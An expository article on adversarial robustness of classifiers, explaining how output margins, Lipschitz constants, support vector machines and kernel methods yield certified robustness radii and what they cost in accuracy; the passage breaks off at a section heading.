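# Margin maximisation and Lipschitz bounds as routes to adversarial robustness, and what each costs in accuracy

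## Scores, margins, slopes and the distance to the decision boundary

Margin maximisation and Lipschitz bounds are two approaches to making a classifier adversarially robust, meaning that it keeps giving the same answer when someone alters its input slightly to make it err. Margin maximisation moves the classifier's decision boundary away from the data. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the classifier's output can change as its input changes. The idea of a large margin comes from support vector machines, which predate deep learning. Robust classifiers are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs than classifiers trained without regard to robustness. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss of accuracy comes from the data and how much from the way they train and certify their networks.

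Most classifiers compute a score (also called a logit), a real number that varies continuously with the input, and then turn the score into a class. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a single score f(x) is enough, and the classifier outputs +1 where f(x) is positive and −1 where it is negative. With more classes, there is one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score (the "argmax"). The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the outcome is a tie, so f(x) = 0 in the two-class case. An image with hundreds or thousands of pixel values is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the boundary is a surface in that space.

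Security researchers were among the first to look for short paths across the decision boundary. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. Their method starts from a malicious file and follows the gradient of the score downhill, staying within a fixed distance of the original, so that the detector labels the file as legitimate. The method needs only a score with a gradient, and it evaded both support vector machines and neural networks.

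Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation that moves an image into a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. One of their small networks misclassified only 1.64% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise nearly twice as large (0.1) caused no errors. The boundary was therefore close to every image, but only in a few directions, and a test with random noise would not have revealed this.

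### Two margins and a slope

The word "margin" has two meanings in this literature, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The output margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class or, with two classes, the label times the score, y·f(x). It is positive exactly when the classifier is right, and computing it takes one run of the network. The input margin is the distance from a correctly classified example to the decision boundary, in the units of the input. Textbooks on support vector machines call these the functional margin and the geometric margin, respectively.

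The robustness radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It is defined at every input, including misclassified ones, and equals the input margin when the input is correctly classified. Size means Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm) unless otherwise stated. The usual alternative is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value.

What connects the two margins is slope. The Lipschitz constant L of a score function is the smallest number such that

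‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

For a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain, the global Lipschitz constant L is the largest length that the gradient reaches anywhere, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A local Lipschitz constant applies the same definition to a limited region, such as a ball around one input, and can be far smaller. A score that is nearly flat over most of the space but steep in one corner has a large global constant and small local constants almost everywhere.

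Every ordinary feed-forward network has a finite L, but computing it exactly is NP-hard and impractical for large networks. It can still be bounded from above by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. Szegedy and colleagues calculated values between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time. The product of these values is close to 800,000. They noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

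Training adjusts a network's weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Two losses matter most here. The hinge loss,

max(0, m − y·f(x)),

is zero once the output margin reaches a target m, and it grows in a straight line below that target. The cross-entropy loss, in its two-class form, is

log(1 + exp(−τ·y·f(x))),

where the temperature τ is a positive factor that common software sets to 1. This is the convention of Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*. Other papers divide by the temperature, so that a high temperature in one is a low temperature in another. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the output margin grows and never reaches zero at any finite score. With several classes and τ = 1, it becomes log(1 + Σ exp(f_k(x) − f_y(x))), where the sum runs over the wrong classes k, so it too depends only on differences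 between scores. Neither loss contains a distance in input space.

### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

A bound on the slope turns an output margin into a statement about distance. Take an input x with a positive score, and let x′ be any input where the predicted class is different, so that f(x′) ≤ 0. Then

|f(x)| ≤ f(x) − f(x′) ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

and therefore ‖x − x′‖ ≥ |f(x)| / L.

The left-hand inequality holds because f(x′) is not positive, and the right-hand one follows from the definition of L. The same argument works for a negative score with the signs reversed. No perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/L can therefore change the class, whatever method an attacker uses. A proven lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary is called a certified radius, or certificate. If a network has a score of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, its certified radius is 0.3. For a 1-Lipschitz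 network, one built so that L is at most 1, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score.

With more than two classes a constant appears in the denominator. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that if the whole vector of scores is L-Lipschitz, the robustness radius of a correctly classified input is at least

output margin / (√2 · L).

The factor of √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the true class's score and raise another class's score at the same time. A perturbation of length ε moves the score vector by at most Lε, so the squares of the two changes add up to at most (Lε)². Together, the two changes can therefore narrow the gap between the scores by at most √2·Lε, and they reach this limit only when they are equally large.

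If we know only that each score is L-Lipschitz on its own, a perturbation of size ε could lower the top score by Lε and raise the runner-up by Lε. The margin can therefore shrink by 2Lε, so we divide it by 2L to get a safe radius. Dividing by √2·L instead would overstate the radius by 41%. This case arises in randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks, shows that after a suitable transformation each smoothed score has slope at most 1/σ, where σ is the noise level. Dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the standard smoothing certificate.

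With a global Lipschitz constant, one steep region anywhere in the input space shrinks the certificate everywhere. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) had already given a local version. It uses the steepest slope that the difference between the predicted class's score and a rival's reaches within a distance R of the input. The certificate is the score difference at the input divided by that slope, or R if R is smaller, for the rival class that gives the smallest value. R is chosen to make the certificate as large as possible. The bound is exact for linear classifiers.

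They argued that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, so its global Lipschitz constant describes only the transitions. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds. Using local constants requires a separate calculation for every input. They did this for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, but the computation grows quickly with depth. Their argument is also more about the scores than the boundary, since a different score function can have the same boundary but change at one gentle rate everywhere, which would make its global constant as tight as its local ones.

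Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the looseness comes from in a small convolutional network. They compared four quantities, each at least as large as the one before:

- the margin divided by a computable upper bound on L;
- the margin divided by the true global constant;
- the margin divided by the local constant;
- the smallest adversarial perturbation.

In a normally trained network, the estimated ratios between neighbours were 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. Their product means that the certified radius was about 80 times smaller than the perturbations an attack found, with a median of 0.012 against 0.97. Nearly all of that gap came from the crude upper bound on L. Including the certificate in the training loss made it quite tight, reducing the ratios to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15 and raising the median certified radius to 1.02. The ratios are estimates, since the true constants had to be approximated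 from the largest gradients found, but the difference between the two networks is too large to be an artefact.

The same arithmetic also runs backwards. A ceiling on the slope keeps the boundary at a distance, and a floor under the slope brings it close. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, used this to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples very near their inputs. Their argument has three ingredients, each of which holds with high probability:

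- the score at the input is no larger than some constant a;
- the gradient there has length at least C;
- within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

The slope therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that ball. Moving downhill by 2a/C lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. Because a and C do not grow with the number of input values d, the perturbation's length is of order ‖x‖/√d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, √d is about 55, so the perturbation is around 2% of ‖x‖, up to a constant that the theorem leaves open. The result covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, so it does not describe any deployed classifier, but it does show that small robustness radii can arise before training.

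### Why neither number means anything by itself

On the number line, the classifiers f(x) = x and g(x) = 100x both assign +1 to positive numbers and −1 to negative ones, so both have their decision boundary at zero. At the input 0.5, with true label +1, their output margins are 0.5 and 50, and their Lipschitz constants are 1 and 100. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives 0.5 in both cases, which is the distance from the input to the boundary. Although f and g make the same predictions, g would seem a hundred times safer than f if we compared only their margins, and a hundred times more fragile if we compared only their Lipschitz constants.

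Béthune and colleagues observe that dividing any network's scores by the network's Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions, accuracy and resistance to attack. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding observation about temperature scaling, a common way of correcting a trained network's confidence by dividing its scores by a constant. This divides the margin and L by the same factor, so the certified radius does not change.

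The losses, however, depend on the scale of the scores. At the input 0.5, with τ = 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.47 for f and about 2 × 10⁻²² for g. The hinge loss with a target of m = 1 is 0.5 for f and zero for g. A training algorithm that is free to multiply the scores can drive the loss towards zero on correctly classified examples without moving the boundary. If L has a fixed ceiling, the algorithm can no longer do this once the slope reaches the ceiling, and a larger output margin then guarantees a larger distance to the boundary.

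Brau and colleagues plotted the output margins of two networks around a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. One was an ordinary ResNet-56 (a 56-layer image classifier) and the other was a Lipschitz-bounded network. The ResNet's margin was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which with L = 1 corresponds to an output margin of only about 0.34. Its radius was therefore more than three times the distance within which the ResNet's margin fell to zero, even though its margin was about thirty times smaller.

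If anything, the comparison favours the ResNet. A perturbation of length 0.07 reaches its boundary, so its true radius cannot be much larger and may be smaller, whereas 0.24 is a guaranteed minimum. However, the comparison covers only one image, and 0.24 is a small distance. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of the image, it changes each by roughly one brightness level out of 255.

### Measuring robustness from above and below

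Researchers would like to report robust accuracy at a given perturbation size ε, which is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and whose robustness radius is at least ε. At ε = 0 this is clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unperturbed data. For larger ε, the exact figure is infeasible to compute for networks of a useful size. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), notes that deciding exactly whether an input is robust is NP-complete for common networks. Unless P = NP, no fast method can even guarantee a fixed fraction of the true radius.

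Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of examples still classified correctly after a stated attack, is an upper bound because a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed. Certified robust accuracy, the share of examples that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least ε, is a lower bound because some examples without a sufficient certificate are still robust.

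The width of the interval depends on the network and the certificate. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang et al., 2025) lists clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for several networks on CIFAR-10. One network, trained with STAPS, a certified training method outside the Lipschitz family, had a clean accuracy of 79.8%. When an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 2/255, its accuracy was 65.9% under attack and 62.7% with a certificate, so the true value lies within a range of about three points. A narrow interval means that the measurement is precise, but the network may still perform poorly. A network trained with interval bound propagation had a gap of only 0.1 points at 8/255 (35.4% under attack and 35.3% certified), but its clean accuracy was 48.9%.

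The two bounds have to refer to the same kind of perturbation. In the same comparison, a Lipschitz-bounded network called BRONet-L scored 68.8% under the 2/255 attack but had a higher certified accuracy, 70.6%, because the certificate was for a Euclidean radius of only 36/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 amounts to a Euclidean distance of about 111/255. At 108/255, the nearest radius in the comparison, BRONet-L's certified accuracy was 42.5%. Its Euclidean certificates therefore cover at most 42.5% of the images against that attack, and the interval between the two bounds is more than 26 points wide.

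The interval can also widen with ε, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports for Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. The paper attributes this partly to the Lipschitz bounds, which are tight for small perturbations but less tight for large ones, and partly to attacks, which overestimate worst-case robustness.

An empirical estimate of robustness stands only until someone designs a stronger attack, which has happened often. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that many of the defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 were found inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. A certificate also covers future attacks, but only if the value of L behind it really is an upper bound. Overestimating L only shrinks the certified radius, but underestimating it voids the guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe how flaws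 in a certification program led it to certify 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

Even a sound certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog with a certified radius of 0.5, it will make the same mistake on every image within 0.5 of the original. A classifier that always answers "dog" has an infinite robustness radius everywhere, but on ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions, and any robustness figure means little without the clean accuracy beside it.

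The certified radius of a correctly classified example is its output margin divided by √2·L, where L is the Lipschitz bound on the scores. Margin maximisation increases the numerator, but it must hold the scale of the scores fixed, because multiplying every score by 100 makes the margin 100 times larger without moving the decision boundary. Lipschitz bounding limits the denominator and relies on the loss to increase the margin within that limit.

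## Support vector machines: the largest margin and the smallest slope are one problem

Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed the support vector machine in its modern form in the early 1990s. The simplest version separates two classes with a linear score,

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a vector with one weight for each input value and b is a constant offset. The decision boundary is then a flat surface, or hyperplane, at right angles to w. Moving the input by δ changes the score by w·δ. The size of this change is at most ‖w‖·‖δ‖, and it reaches that limit when δ points along w. The Lipschitz constant of a linear score is therefore the length of its weight vector, L = ‖w‖, and the slope is the same everywhere.

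For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the certified radius |f(x)|/L is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) gives the same formula for the distance from a point to a hyperplane, so the certificate is exact. The perturbation −f(x)·w/‖w‖² has this length and takes the score to zero. With several classes, each with its own weight vector, Hein and Andriushchenko's bound gives the exact robustness radius as the minimum of (w_c − w_j)·x / ‖w_c − w_j‖ over the rival classes j, where c is the predicted class.

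Suppose that some hyperplane separates the training examples without error. Usually many do, and the hard-margin support vector machine is the one whose nearest example lies farthest away. Finding it means choosing w and b to maximise the smallest value of

y_i(w·x_i + b) / ‖w‖

over the examples x_i with labels y_i. Rescaling the score changes neither the hyperplane nor this ratio, so we can fix the scale as we like. If we fix the smallest output margin at 1, the problem becomes

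minimise ‖w‖, subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i,

and the input margin of the nearest examples is 1/‖w‖. If we instead fix ‖w‖ at 1, the problem is to make the smallest output margin as large as possible. Minimising ‖w‖ is a search for the smallest Lipschitz constant that still leaves every example an output margin of 1. Maximising the output margin at ‖w‖ = 1 is a search for the largest margin among 1-Lipschitz linear scores. Both lead to the same hyperplane, because both maximise the same ratio.

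### What one outlier costs

The hard-margin machine must classify every training example correctly, so a single unusual example can decide where the boundary goes. Suppose the points at −3 and −2 on the number line are labelled negative, and those at 2 and 3 are labelled positive, as is an outlier at −1. A boundary at −1.5 makes no errors, but the points at −2 and −1 are only 0.5 away from it. A boundary at 0 misclassifies the outlier, but the other four points are all at least 2 away from it.

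Which boundary is better depends on how far an attacker can move the points. The table shows how many of the five points each boundary classifies correctly with a robustness radius of at least ε.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at −1.5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Boundary at 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A more flexible classifier would not remove this choice. The points at −2 and −1 have different labels and are 1 apart, so no classifier can get both right with a radius above 0.5 for each. The boundary at 0 does not reduce accuracy on new data if the outlier is a labelling mistake, but if positive examples often occur near −1, it misclassifies all of those.

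The soft-margin machine allows such errors at a price. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)),

which adds up the hinge losses of the examples and weighs them against the squared slope. The constant C sets the rate of exchange. For the boundary at −1.5, the line that gives the nearest points an output margin of 1 has a slope of 2, so the cost is ½·2² = 2, with no hinge loss. For the boundary at 0, a slope of 0.5 is enough, and ½·0.5² = 0.125. The outlier's score is −0.5, which gives it a hinge loss of 1.5, so the total is 0.125 + 1.5C.

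At C = 0.5 the objective is 0.875 for the boundary at 0 and 2 for the other boundary. At C = 2 the values are 3.125 and 2. The lower value in each case is the minimum over all lines, although at C = 0.5 some other lines also attain it. For every C from 0.5 to 2, the slope that minimises the objective is C itself, so in this small example the penalty constant sets the Lipschitz constant.

We can write the same trade-off with the score's slope fixed at 1. Let g = f/‖w‖ and m = 1/‖w‖. Each hinge loss is then max(0, m − y·g(x)) / m, so for a given m the best g is the 1-Lipschitz linear score with the smallest total hinge loss at target m. With m = 0.5, the total is 0 for the boundary at −1.5 and 1.5 for the boundary at 0. With m = 2, the totals are 3.5 and 3, so the boundary at 0 is better. A large target has the same effect as a small C, in that it moves the boundary farther from most examples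 but leaves a few closer to it or on the wrong side.

### The norm penalty as an adversary with a shared budget

So far the penalty on ‖w‖ has come from geometry, but Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) derived it from an adversary in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. They used robust optimisation, which describes uncertainty by a set of possible values rather than by probabilities and looks for a solution that works for every value in the set (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*). Here the uncertain values are the positions of the training examples.

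Let an adversary move each of the n training examples by some δ_i, subject to a total budget: ‖δ_1‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖ ≤ c. If no hyperplane separates the training set, then for every w and b

the largest possible value of Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b)) = c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)).

The left side is the worst total hinge loss that the adversary can cause, and the right side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the norm, so minimising one also minimises the other. The penalty is ‖w‖ rather than ½‖w‖², but Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent once the constant multiplying the penalty is adjusted.

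The proof has two steps:

- Moving example i by δ_i lowers its output margin by at most ‖w‖·‖δ_i‖, so its hinge loss rises by at most that much. Over the whole sample the rise is at most c‖w‖.
- Since the data are not separable, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary, whatever w and b are. Its hinge loss already grows in a straight line. If the adversary spends the entire budget pushing this one example farther in the wrong direction, the loss rises by exactly c‖w‖.

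The condition on separability matters. The five points above are separable, and with a budget of c = 0.1 the penalised and robust problems have different solutions. The penalised problem has its minimum at the widest margin, with the boundary at −1.5 and a slope of 2. In the robust problem, a boundary at −1.2 with a slope of 10 gives the outlier an output margin of 2, and pushing the outlier 0.1 towards the boundary still leaves it a margin of 1. The worst-case loss is zero, as it is for a steep line through −1.5, so the robust problem does not favour the wider margin.

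More important for security is that the budget c covers the whole sample. With 60,000 training images and c = 60, the adversary can move every image by 0.001 or a single image by 60. An attacker who faces a deployed classifier is under no such limit, and can change every input by up to ε. For a linear score this attacker's best move is again straight towards the boundary, so the worst-case loss becomes

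Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i) + ε‖w‖).

The norm is now inside each hinge, and it counts once for every example that ends up with an output margin below 1. With the boundary at 0 and a slope of 0.5, the total hinge loss is 1.5. A budget of 1 shared across the examples raises the loss to 2, while a budget of 1 for each example raises it to 3.

Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets for each example as too conservative. To cover every perturbation their shared budget c allows, each example needs its own budget of c, so the total can reach nc and the penalty can be up to n times as large. They also cite evidence that for neutral noise the norm-regularised machine often does better than one trained against separate budgets. Their argument is good for noise, which rarely hits every example in its worst direction, but weak for attackers, who choose that direction each time. The equivalence therefore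 explains why penalising the norm brings some robustness, but c does not give a radius ε within which test inputs are safe, which still has to be calculated from the output margin and ‖w‖.

A later version avoids the condition on separability. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani let the adversary change the data distribution, with a limit on the amount of probability moved times the distance. When labels cannot change, familiar norm penalties are special cases, and the limit sets the weight of the penalty. The adversary can now move a tiny fraction of one example so far that its hinge loss is large, whether or not the data were separable. This makes the mathematics cleaner, but moving a tiny amount of probability a long way is even less like making a small change to every image.

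### Perturbations measured in other norms

The Lipschitz constant equals the Euclidean length of w only if we also measure perturbations by their Euclidean length. For any other norm we need its dual norm, defined as

‖w‖* = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm of the weights is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a linear score, so it is the score's Lipschitz constant for perturbations measured in the original norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the attacker may change every input value by up to ε (the ℓ∞ norm), the best attack changes every value by the full ε, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If the limit is on the total change summed over all values (the ℓ1 norm), the best attack changes only the value with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight.

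For w = (3, 4) and a score of 1, the exact radius is 1/5 in the Euclidean norm, 1/7 in ℓ∞ and 1/4 in ℓ1. These differences are small in two dimensions, but for a CIFAR-10 image and weights of equal size, the ℓ∞ radius is about 55 times smaller than the Euclidean one. The equivalence theorem holds for any norm if the penalty uses the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. An ordinary support vector machine therefore maximises the margin against Euclidean perturbations, and a different hyperplane may have the largest margin against ℓ∞ attacks.

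The attack on malware detectors by Biggio and colleagues may be an example of such a mismatch. Their detector counted keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could only add keywords, up to a total limit (an ℓ1 budget). Against a linear support vector machine, the attacker repeatedly added the same heavily weighted keyword, usually "/Linearized". With the detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade it, whatever the value of C. C controls the penalty on the Euclidean length of w, whereas this attacker exploits the largest single weight. The experiments did not include a penalty on the largest weight, so the mismatch is only a likely explanation.

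### Kernels put the margin in another space

Many data sets have no good flat boundary. Kernel machines therefore map each input x to a point Φ(x) in a feature space, which often has infinitely many dimensions, and use a linear score there, f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b. Training doesn't need Φ itself, only the kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, which measures how similar two inputs are. All the results for linear scores still hold in the feature space, where ‖w‖ is the slope and 1/‖w‖ is the margin of the hard-margin machine. But an attacker changes x directly, and Φ(x) only through x, so a margin in feature space protects an input only if small changes to x cause small changes to Φ(x).

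Xu and colleagues give an extreme case where this fails. Their kernel equals 1 if two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise, so any two different inputs are √2 apart in feature space, however similar they are. The machine can fit its training set perfectly with a positive margin. But it assigns every new input the same label, the sign of b, and its test error stays as large as 50%.

The most common choice, the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between x and x′, behaves better. The parameter γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The squared distance in feature space is

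‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) = 2 − 2·exp(−γd²) ≤ 2γd²,

where the last step uses the fact that 1 − e^(−t) is never more than t. Therefore

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · √(2γ) · d.

The Lipschitz constant in input space is at most ‖w‖√(2γ), so no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| / (‖w‖√(2γ)) can change the class. This is a certificate for a nonlinear classifier, and it requires almost no computation.

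It can also be very loose. If the training set is just two points with opposite labels, 2 apart, then by symmetry the boundary is halfway between them for every γ, and the true input margin is always 1. With γ = 0.01, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1.01 and the certified radius is 0.99. With γ = 10, the bound rises to 6.3 and the certified radius falls to 0.16. Even the exact Lipschitz constant, about 2.7, would certify only 0.37. At γ = 10 the score forms a narrow bump around each training point and is nearly flat between them, so its steepest slope has little to do with the distance to the boundary. For a linear score, maximising the margin also minimises the slope, but here the slope is steeper than it needs to be even though the margin is as large as possible.

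Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound avoids the global Lipschitz constant, but for Gaussian-kernel machines they had to bound the contribution of each pair of training points separately, and they describe the result as not very tight. The equivalence theorem also weakens, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a Gaussian kernel makes any training set separable in feature space, so the norm penalty gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

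An upper bound can still be useful for training. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary move each example by up to δ in feature space. For the squared loss, the worst case is exactly (|y − f(x)| + δ‖w‖)², with the norm again inside each example's loss. This is easy to minimise, whereas finding the worst perturbation of the input is generally intractable. The feature-space loss is an upper bound on the loss from the corresponding input perturbations, so making it small limits that loss too. On unperturbed regression data, an untuned default δ often performed about as well as standard kernel regression with a carefully tuned penalty, which suggests that a small δ need not reduce accuracy.

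### Attacks on kernel machines

In the malware experiments, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel was somewhat harder to evade than a linear one, partly because the attack itself failed. The gradient of a Gaussian kernel vanishes far from the training points, so an attacker who follows the slope of the score can stall in a flat region. To counter this, Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the malicious file towards known legitimate files. The term only lengthened the path to evasion against the linear machine, but it considerably raised the rate of evasion for some settings of the Gaussian machine.

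More recent tests were more favourable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked kernel machines and neural networks on several sets of small images. On FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), a support vector machine with a Laplacian kernel, which fades with distance rather than squared distance, was 0.6 points more accurate than a fully connected network on clean images and kept more of its accuracy under attack. An earlier thesis had found that support vector machines with Gaussian kernels were not robust, but Yadav and colleagues found that they were robust when properly tuned.

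Yadav and colleagues' results do not follow the slope bound. Narrower kernels, which have a larger √(2γ), made the machines more robust, and so did less smooth ones. They report that *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) had also found that support vector machines resisted gradient attacks better when the Gaussian kernel was carefully made less smooth. One possible reason is that a narrow kernel can steepen the score without bringing the boundary any closer, as in the two-point example, so the bound overstates the danger. Another is that narrow kernels create flat regions where gradient attacks stall, so the attacks may understate it. Yadav and colleagues repeated their tests with an attack that does not use gradients and found no sign of stalling in the standard kernel machines. But they list as a limitation that their main attacks were designed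 for neural networks, and they offer no certificates.

Kernel ridge regression combines a squared loss with a penalty on ‖w‖². In these tests, changing the strength of the penalty had surprisingly little effect on robustness until the penalty became very large, when robustness rose and clean accuracy fell.

The most robust models also tended to be the least accurate. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 40/255 reduced the Gaussian support vector machine to 16.2% accuracy. Gaussian kernel logistic regression, which replaces the hinge loss with cross-entropy, kept 73.4%, but its clean accuracy was lower than almost every other model's. The loss may not be the only cause of this difference, since the researchers tuned each model separately for clean accuracy and searched different settings for the two.

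## Lipschitz functions as large-margin classifiers, and what they promise on unseen data

A linear score with the largest margin also has the smallest slope, but with a Gaussian kernel the slope can be steeper than the margin requires. The two goals coincide again once the score may be any Lipschitz function. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, studied this case because they wanted large-margin classifiers for data that have distances but no coordinates. An example is text strings compared by edit distance, the number of changes that turn one string into another. They kept the hard-margin problem and replaced the length of the weight vector with the Lipschitz constant:

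minimise L, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where f may be any Lipschitz function on the space.

The solution depends on the separation s, the smallest distance between two training examples of different classes. For the closest such pair, f is at least 1 at the positive example and at most −1 at the negative one. It therefore changes by at least 2 over a distance of s, so L ≥ 2/s. To reach this limit, let X₊ and X₋ be the positive and negative training examples, let dist(x, X₊) be the distance from x to the nearest positive one, and take

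g(x) = (dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊)) / s.

When x moves, each of the two distances changes by at most the length of the move, so the slope of g is at most 2/s. At a positive example the second distance is zero and the first is at least s, so g is at least 1. At a negative example g is at most −1 for the same reason. The smallest possible Lipschitz constant L is therefore 2/s, which guarantees an input margin of 1/L = s/2.

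In Euclidean space, no classifier can be robust at a radius greater than s/2 around every training point, because balls of that size around the closest pair with opposite labels would overlap. In the earlier example of two training points with opposite labels, 2 apart, g has a slope of 1 and certifies a radius of 1, the true distance to the boundary. The Gaussian kernel machine with γ = 10 had the same boundary but certified only 0.16.

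Other functions solve the problem too. Place an upward-opening cone of slope 2/s on each training example, with its tip at the height of the label, and take the lowest cone at every x. This gives the highest function that equals the labels on the training set and respects the slope limit:

f_high(x) = min over i of (y_i + (2/s)·dist(x, x_i)).

Downward-opening cones give the lowest one,

f_low(x) = max over i of (y_i − (2/s)·dist(x, x_i)),

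and any weighted average of the two is also a solution. The even average has the same sign as g, and g is positive exactly where the nearest training example is positive. Both therefore make the same predictions as the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. Von Luxburg and Bousquet call it surprising that this old rule is a large-margin classifier. It also works where no hyperplane can. If opposite corners of a unit square share a label, no line separates the classes, but the separation is 1 and the nearest-neighbour rule has a margin of 0.5 at every corner.

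The two solutions predict the same classes and have the same Lipschitz constant, but their certificates differ. In the earlier five-point example, −3 and −2 are negative, −1, 2 and 3 are positive, the boundary is at −1.5, and L = 2. At the point 3, g has a score of 5 and certifies a radius of 2.5, while the average of the cones has a score of 1 and certifies 0.5; the true distance to the boundary is 4.5. A minimal Lipschitz constant guarantees a good certificate only for the closest pair of points from opposite classes.

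Von Luxburg and Bousquet also showed that Lipschitz classifiers correspond to hyperplanes in a Banach space (a vector space with lengths but not necessarily angles). They mapped each data point to a vector in this space while preserving all distances, which turns every Lipschitz function into a linear function whose norm is its Lipschitz constant L. Their optimisation problem reduces to the ordinary support vector machine when f must be linear in the original inputs, and the nearest-neighbour rule is a solution when f can be any Lipschitz function. They also gave a soft-margin version that a linear program can solve, but warned that it might overfit because it searches through all Lipschitz functions.

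### The Wasserstein distance limits the margin

The separation depends on a single pair of examples. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, related the margin to a quantity that depends on all of them. Think of each class as one kilogram of sand, divided evenly among its training examples. The Wasserstein-1 distance W between the classes is the smallest average distance that the sand must travel to turn one class into the other. They proved that

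1/L ≤ W/2.

The proof uses the fact that W also equals the largest difference between the two classes' average scores that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce. The Lipschitz classifier f averages at least 1 on the positive examples and at most −1 on the negative ones. Dividing f by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function whose averages differ by at least 2/L, so W is at least 2/L.

If the classes are close together in this sense, any score that separates them with an output margin of 1 must be steep. The converse fails because W is an average, whereas the hard margin depends on the worst pair. In the five-point example, W is 3.83, which allows a margin of up to 1.92, but the actual margin is 0.5. Removing the outlier at −1 raises W by 30%, to 5, and quadruples the margin to 2. A 1-Lipschitz function that attains W has the highest average certificate, if errors count as negative, but it can misclassify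 many examples.

### Two ways of counting what a margin rules out

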